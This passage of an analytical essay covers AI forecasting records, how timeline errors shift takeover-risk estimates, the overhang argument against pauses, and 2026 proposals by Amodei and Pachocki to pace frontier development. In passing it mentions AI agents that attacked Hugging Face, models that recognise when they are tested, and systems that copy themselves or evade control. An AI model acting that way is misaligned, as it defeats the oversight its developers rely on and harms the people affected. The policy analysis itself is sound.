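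Three months later the group decided that it had overcorrected. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, and that it had reached this level five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4 percent. All of them now expect that, unless somebody deliberately slows development, a company in 2027 would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human researchers.

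The same forecasters have revised their views in both directions within 20 months. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's original model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for it had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

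The November revision relies heavily on one uncertain estimate. Assigning 80 percent of a doubling to AI, as METR did, gives the figure of 1.7 (2^0.8 = 1.74). At the low end of METR's range, an overall factor of 1.3, the same calculation gives only 1.23. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that people should expect faster progress, but thinks many were reacting late to things Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

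Naam calculates from the companies' own data that AI completes 80 percent of research tasks that take a person 16 minutes at OpenAI or 9 minutes at Google. The curve in *AI 2027* is more than 100 times too high by this standard. *AI 2027* based its curve on METR's test tasks and warned that real work might be very different, so the gap is less a failed prediction than evidence that the tests overstate what the models can do. The gap still matters for takeover risk, because a takeover would require AI to do unfamiliar work reliably and without help.

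Older forecasts of fast AI progress have mixed records too. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reviews one that Kokotajlo made in 2021. AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022, three years before he expected, but the wave of AI-written propaganda he predicted did not appear. *Situational Awareness* (2026) grades an essay of the same name that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024. It finds AI revenue well behind his path to about $100 billion a year, with OpenAI at around $25 billion and Anthropic at almost $20 billion in spring 2026. But Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, so a shortfall of that size could disappear within months.

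When the surveyed experts and superforecasters were wrong, they usually underestimated progress, especially in test scores and revenue. Overestimates were more common among people who already expected very fast progress, and on questions about how governments and the public would react. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), another forecaster's check on predictions for the year, shows that progress can also vary widely between abilities. Several AI systems got a perfect score at the 2026 Olympiad, but none could yet turn a one-paragraph request into a first-rate ten-hour text adventure game.

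### If the risk comes five years sooner

A forecaster who underestimates the speed of AI will misjudge the risk in the next few years much more than the risk over the whole century. If everything that could cause an AI catastrophe arrives five years sooner than the forecaster assumed, the corrected probability of a catastrophe by the end of 2030 is the one they had given for 2035, and the corrected probability by the end of 2100 is the one they would have given for 2105.

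The superforecasters' 2022 forecasts imply a risk of 0.036 percentage points a year from 2031 to 2050 and 0.028 points a year after that. At the earlier rate, their forecast for 2035 would have been about 0.19 percent (0.01 + 5 × 0.036). If the later rate continued for five years beyond 2100, the total would rise from 2.13 to 2.27 percent.

| Superforecasters' risk of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Share of the total that falls by 2030 |
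|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they forecast in 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.5% |
| The same forecast, five years sooner | 0.19% | 0.87% | 2.27% | 8% |
| As they forecast in 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% | 4% |

The risk by 2030 becomes 19 times as large, while the total risk to 2100 grows by less than 7 percent. The effect is smaller for a forecast that already includes substantial near-term risk. For the LEAP experts of 2026, the same correction would raise the risk by 2030 from 0.3 to about 0.7 percent and the total risk from 5 to 5.3 percent.

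The superforecasters' revision between 2022 and 2026 looks much like such a shift. Their figure for 2030 matches a shift of two and a half years, and their figure for 2050 matches a shift of about five. They may have realised that AI was ahead of schedule without coming to see it as more dangerous. But the two surveys may have had different respondents, so this is only one possible explanation.

A forecast could realistically be wrong by five years, which is roughly how far off the biology experts were. An error that size would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to have defences ready by 2030 or 2035, but very little to someone who only wanted to know whether humanity would survive the century.

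The calculation assumes that the speed of AI progress affects when the danger comes but not how large it is. The LEAP experts disagree, since their estimate for 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow. If they are right, a forecaster who underestimates the speed of progress also underestimates the total risk, and the table understates the long-run risk.

### Why a good record on test scores is not a record on catastrophe

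The experts were less wrong about AI progress than the superforecasters, which supports their view of how fast AI will advance. Their record provides little evidence about what AI will do once it is powerful, or whether they are right to expect more danger. No forecast of an AI catastrophe has ever come true, and the absence of one so far hardly distinguishes a good forecaster from a bad one.

Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 0.01 percent chance by some date and another gives it 1 percent. If the date passes safely, the first person gave that outcome a 99.99 percent chance and the second gave it 99 percent, so the result favours the first by only about 1.01 to 1. Around 300 independent questions of this kind would all have to end safely to favour the first person by 20 to 1. A single catastrophe would favour the second by 100 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent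 it.

Forecasters who habitually predict that nothing will happen can also look skilled. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that assumed no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. The same rule would have scored well on financial crises and pandemics in most years.

Estimates of small probabilities are also unusually sensitive to the format of the question. In a survey of college graduates that the Forecasting Research Institute ran separately from the tournament, the median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when the question asked for a percentage. When it asked for odds of one in some number and gave examples of other rare events for comparison, the median was about one in 15 million. The first answer is about 750,000 times the second. Regular forecasters have more practice with small numbers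 and are probably affected less. But the superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament differed only eightfold on extinction from AI, so even a small effect of format could account for a good part of the gap.

Forecast dates also depend on how a question is worded. AI Impacts got answers 56 years apart from two wordings of one question about full automation, so it isn't clear which answer to compare with a later outcome. By contrast, a forecaster who is off by five years on a virology test has made a measurable error.

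### Which premises divide optimists from pessimists

If forecasters' records can't settle who is right about catastrophe, it helps to know what optimists and pessimists disagree about. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast argued about AI between 2018 and 2026. For each conclusion, the models listed the supporting premises, including unstated ones, and sorted them into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. The study then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to look for premises that could not both be true.

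In 82 percent of the pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. The table shows where the arguments first diverged, leaving out disagreements that would disappear if the two people settled an earlier one.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises in the pairs | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
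| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Forecasts caused more than twice as many disagreements as their share of the premises would suggest, while facts about the present caused half as many as their share would suggest. The optimists and pessimists mostly wanted the same things and described today's AI in similar terms. Pessimists argued that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would leave no place for people, or that technology would advance faster than people could oversee it. Optimists replied that nobody has a credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and that there is no reason a designed system would acquire the drives that evolution gave animals.

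In arguments about jobs, by contrast, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts, mainly whether new work would replace the old as it had in the past. Many of those should resolve with time. Causal claims about existential risk are harder to test, because the decisive test might be the catastrophe itself.

The percentages are uncertain. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and a statement from 2018 may conflict with one from 2026 only because AI changed in between. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they did not check how the models classified the disagreements. Koçak and colleagues point out that months of direct discussion between sceptics and worried forecasters had led to a similar conclusion, which makes the general pattern more credible than the exact percentages.

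A forecasting track record could help settle only part of the dispute between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually, that people have always found countermeasures to new technology, and that many well-behaved AI systems will contain the bad ones. Yampolskiy argued that controlling a superintelligence forever would mean keeping the most complex software ever written free of errors for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. Forecasts of test scores and time horizons provide some evidence on whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. The two also disagree about whether people could recover from a serious failure of control, and no forecaster has a track record on that question.

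## What slowing down would do, and whether one worry crowds out the other

Nobody can safely test whether people would recover from a serious failure of control. One precaution is to develop AI more slowly, which would leave more time to prevent such a failure. Opponents reply that a pause could make AI more dangerous, because developers would have unused chips and methods when it ended and could exploit them all at once.

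### How a pause could store up danger

The opponents' argument has four premises:

1. A pause stops developers from training larger models, but manufacturers keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods.
2. The largest model that a developer could train therefore keeps growing during the pause.
3. When the pause ends, developers go straight to models of that size.
4. A sudden jump in ability is more dangerous than the same progress in small steps, because people get no time to study the levels in between.

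As a made-up example, suppose new chips double the effective size of the largest training run every year and better methods double it again, so that it normally grows fourfold a year. Now suppose governments halt large training runs for a year.

| What continues during the pause | Largest possible run when it ends | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods | 4 times the old size | None |
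| Methods only | 2 times | 6 months |
| Neither | The same size | 12 months |

If chips and methods both keep improving, developers end the year where they would have been anyway, and nobody has seen the intermediate models. But the third premise is somewhat too strong, because a very large training run takes months and engineers who have skipped the intermediate sizes would probably run into unexpected problems. There would still be some delay.

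Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, applied similar reasoning to the harnesses that turn language models into agents. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, he argued, a small extra investment could suddenly make AI much more capable. He called this unused potential "dry tinder". Working on agents in 2023 would use up some of it early. He guessed that speeding up progress by one day this way would slow later progress by half a day, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

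Let r be the part of a day that comes back later, and v the value of a later day compared with a day now. A one-day pause then has a net value of

1 − r × v

Christiano guessed that for technical safety research, a day with very powerful AI systems to study was worth about two days in 2023 (v = 2). With r = 0.5, a pause then has no net benefit, which fits his ambivalence about many kinds of pause. For policy, he expected the value of a day to double several more times. If v were 4, each day of pause would produce a net loss equivalent to one day. Christiano was defending the publication of what models can do, and did not recommend speeding up agents. He guessed that the benefits of publication were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress.

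Since 2023, Christiano has come to see a high risk of takeover within three years, so the valuable later days may already have arrived. If v is 1 and r is still 0.5, each day of pause gains half a day under his formula, which supports slowing down.

He also welcomed agents because he expected them to work in steps people could follow, and he thought they might become as useful as humans before they began seriously cheating on their objectives. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that developers would instead train agents by reinforcement learning on long, complicated tasks, which would make them hard to audit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were closer to the commenter's prediction, although investigators could still learn a good deal from their written reasoning.

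### What a pause would have to stop

Given the table, an obvious reply is to limit chips as well. A footnote in Christiano's post supports this. He points out that speeding up every kind of progress by one day brings powerful AI one day closer, with no later slowdown to offset it. By the same logic, stopping everything would create no overhang. He also thought that r was well below zero for more and better chips, so a day's delay in chip production should delay AI by more than a day.

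Stopping everything is much harder than stopping large training runs. Researchers can develop methods in small experiments that no inspector would notice, so the middle row of the table is more realistic than the last. A limit on chip production would also affect everyone who buys chips for other purposes.

Another reply is that people could use the time to narrow the control gap. They would have the same year without a pause, so this reply holds only if a pause makes safety work faster or more useful. It plausibly does both, because companies can move staff from training to safety, and findings about a model stay relevant for longer if a successor doesn't replace it within months.

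AI would keep becoming more capable during a halt in training. OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 with little apparent change in pretraining, and users would keep finding latent capabilities in the models they already had. This weakens the case for pausing only pretraining, but latent capability is also a reason to slow down. Christiano wrote that if existing models could already transform society in the right harness, the most important thing would be to notice this, slow progress beyond GPT-4, and get the useful work out of relatively safe models.

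### Amodei's plan and the pauses of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. He wrote that studying their alignment then would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. He thinks that current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He was alarmed by how fast AI was helping to build its successors and by the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

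He proposed that each leading company give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which would let companies check that their rivals were keeping their promises. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and protect models from theft, so that China could not use a slowdown to overtake the United States.

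OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its September post on the path to Astra. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it had more safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, less than two months later. Pauses of this length make sense if the control gap consists mostly of faults that engineers can find and repair in a few weeks, such as weak containment or poor monitoring. They do little about a training method that rewards the wrong behaviour, unless the company also changes the method.

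On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that smaller research projects continued and that Amodei promised a longer delay if he was not satisfied by January.

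At METR's rate, AI time horizons grow by about a quarter in six weeks. Six weeks is a short delay compared with the year or two Amodei hoped for. Anthropic alone decides whether it has made enough progress. Methods also keep accumulating because of the smaller projects, as in the middle row of the table.

### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

Amodei's November essay also proposes a law against a fully automated cycle in which each AI system builds the next. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model that advanced the frontier to help develop its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has begun with 14 days and exempts safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares this approach to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

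A fixed wait between models matters more as AI development speeds up. Suppose the first model takes 120 days to build, and each later one takes half as long because its predecessor is a better researcher. The tenth model would be ready after about 240 days with no waits, 366 days with a 14-day wait between models, and 780 days with a 60-day wait. The 60-day wait makes up half of the time between the first and second models, but almost all of the time between the ninth and tenth. The actual delay would be shorter, since older models could keep working on the successor while the newest one was on hold.

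This proposal assumes that people can learn enough about a new model in two or three months. That could be true if the model behaves badly in ordinary tests, but it is much less likely if the model can recognise when it is being tested. An agency's power to extend the wait helps only if its staff can tell when they don't yet understand the model.

### Common limits tied to perplexity

In a November 2026 post for OpenAI, Pachocki suggests that developers agree on limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. The wait would have no fixed length. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning, which he expects to become less reliable. Developers would then set another limit and milestone.

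If a pause lasted until a milestone was reached, capability could rise only after control had risen, which would address the control gap. A pause of fixed length cannot guarantee this, because it can end without anyone having learned anything useful. But a milestone might never be reached, or impatient companies might claim to have reached it. In a comment on Davidmanheim's forum post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that nobody is likely to find out soon.

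The most practical difficulty is comparing companies, because they use different test texts, train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. They could correct for the difference in tokens by dividing the total loss on a passage by its length in characters. This would not help if one company had trained on the passage and another had not, so someone would need a shared text that none of them had seen. OpenAI employees said that Pachocki was not making a specific proposal, so these details remain open.

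A company could also cheat. Stein-Perlman thinks it would be easy to worsen a model's perplexity while hardly affecting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberately worsening perplexity on a known text would be simple, but thinks most other measures would be easier to game.

The larger problem, which Pachocki concedes, is that the limit doesn't count gains made after pretraining. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go beyond GPT-4's level, they could have made most of OpenAI's later progress up to GPT-5.2 without breaking the agreement. Mowshowitz writes that the measure misses "at least half the picture", but he finds it useful. He wants every leading company to publish its scores, even before anyone can compare them.

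Stein-Perlman also applies the overhang argument to these limits. Researchers would keep improving their methods while they waited, and a rival that stole the methods could use them all at once, so he would rather cap computing power. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks perplexity is a better basis, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently. Since each measure has a weakness, an agreement could include both, which Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" would allow.

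### The case against slowing down

Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Both governments therefore saw a slowdown as a threat to their own national power. Trump's government has been more open to oversight than to a slowdown. According to Amodei, its September accord with AI companies advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

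The fear of falling behind has some basis. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a six-week delay would use up between 12 and 23 percent of it. Two 90-day waiting periods would use up a six-month lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. Export controls might slow them, and followers who depend on copying American models would slow down too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, particularly if the question is whether China would go on to advance the frontier by itself.

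Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects to giving officials the power to shut AI down. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the regulators. He also fears that established companies with large legal departments would write the rules to keep competitors out. Independent evaluators partly answer his first point, since they would not depend on one agency's judgement. His second is harder to dismiss, because a new company would have to pay for compliance before it earned anything from a leading model.

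Not every company has slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to the same article. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but it would do little to prevent a takeover that began inside a developer, and outsiders would know less about what the newest models can do.

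Delay would also result in deaths that AI could have prevented. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose that AI will eventually prevent a million deaths a year. If a six-week slowdown postpones this by six weeks, about 115,000 more people will die. If takeover would kill everyone, the slowdown would have to lower its probability by only about 0.0014 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation. Someone who thinks takeover is impossible should consider the slowdown a net loss unless it prevents enough near-term harm to outweigh those deaths.

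Others think pacing is much too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such AI first and partly because he believes people can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of that belief in the essay. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that every country joined, which would show how much of his opposition depends on China.

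### Does worry about extinction displace other worries?

Many critics of takeover warnings object to the attention the warnings receive. *Big bang, low bar*, which answers one of these critics, quotes a *Nature* editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday tomorrow when AI poses risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a similar warning from Britain's House of Lords, which called fears for human existence exaggerated but did not rule out catastrophe. The paper itself argues that talk of existential risk reflects the concerns of wealthy countries, and that harms such as organised misinformation in Kenya matter more to people elsewhere.

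Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, who lived in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others saw headlines about its immediate effects on society, and others about its benefits.

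Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants remained much more worried about problems such as bias and lost jobs than about extinction. If the researchers divided participants evenly among the three experiments and three kinds of headline, each group had about 1,200 people, enough to detect a drop in concern as small as about a tenth of the usual spread in answers.

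This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of worry. It does not show what happens after years of news coverage, and people can say they are very worried about two things without having to choose between them. If a parliament passes only one AI bill in a year and that bill is about takeover, it passes none on deepfakes, even if every voter cares about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments do not settle questions about political agendas, funding and expertise. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

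For each effect that critics attribute to talk about extinction, such as more hype and investment, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines whether the effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it distracts anyone from present harms. Investment could also have come before the worry about extinction, if ChatGPT attracted the money and the rapid development that followed made people worry. To settle the matter, researchers would have to trace budgets, staff and legislative time before and after takeover became a prominent topic.

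Warning about extinction may not be an effective way to win attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 study, tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people and found that messages about existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children had the most potential. Campaigners who care mainly about takeover might therefore get more support by talking about jobs, but a law that protects jobs would not necessarily make AI easier to control.

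### Which measures reduce which risk

Some of the competition between the two worries disappears at the level of particular measures, because several of them reduce both risks.

| Measure | Near-term harm | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Keeps criminals from running a stolen model without safeguards | Keeps careless rivals from catching up, and makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere |
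| Incident reporting | Warns possible victims and other companies | Reveals early attempts to evade control |
| Outside testing | Finds dangerous abilities before release | Finds them before the developer relies on the model, if testing starts early enough |
| Patching programmes | Remove flaws that attackers exploit | Close some routes by which a system could spread |
| Screening of DNA orders | Makes pathogens harder to obtain | Little effect |
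| Alignment research | Reduces unauthorized actions, but not deliberate misuse | Addresses the goals that would make a system seek control |
| Waiting period before a model builds its successor | Gives defenders somewhat more time | Slows the growth of systems that could overpower people |

Patching and DNA screening mainly guard against near-term harm, while alignment research and the waiting period mainly guard against takeover. Whether the shared measures serve both purposes depends on their details. A test required only before public release would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Mowshowitz doubts that required risk reports would constrain a company that wanted to evade them, and says that evaluators at the leading companies have not received the full access they were promised.

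Legal liability is mostly a near-term measure. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulations. The prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to prevent a costly breach, but there would be no court to award damages after a takeover.

A shared measure isn't always the best use of money. Suppose the same budget could lower both risks by 6 percent, or lower only takeover risk by 10 percent. Someone who weights the two risks equally should choose the shared measure, but someone who gives takeover more than 60 percent of the weight should choose the specialised one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that near-term harms can worsen other existential risks, which complicates the choice because even a purely near-term measure may have some effect on both. They call for estimates of the strength of these links.

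Money and staff for work on one risk can come from AI development rather than from work on the other risk. Most of the first employees Anthropic moved to alignment, security and safeguards came from the teams that train and run its models. In that case, work on both risks grew by drawing staff away from building more capable AI.
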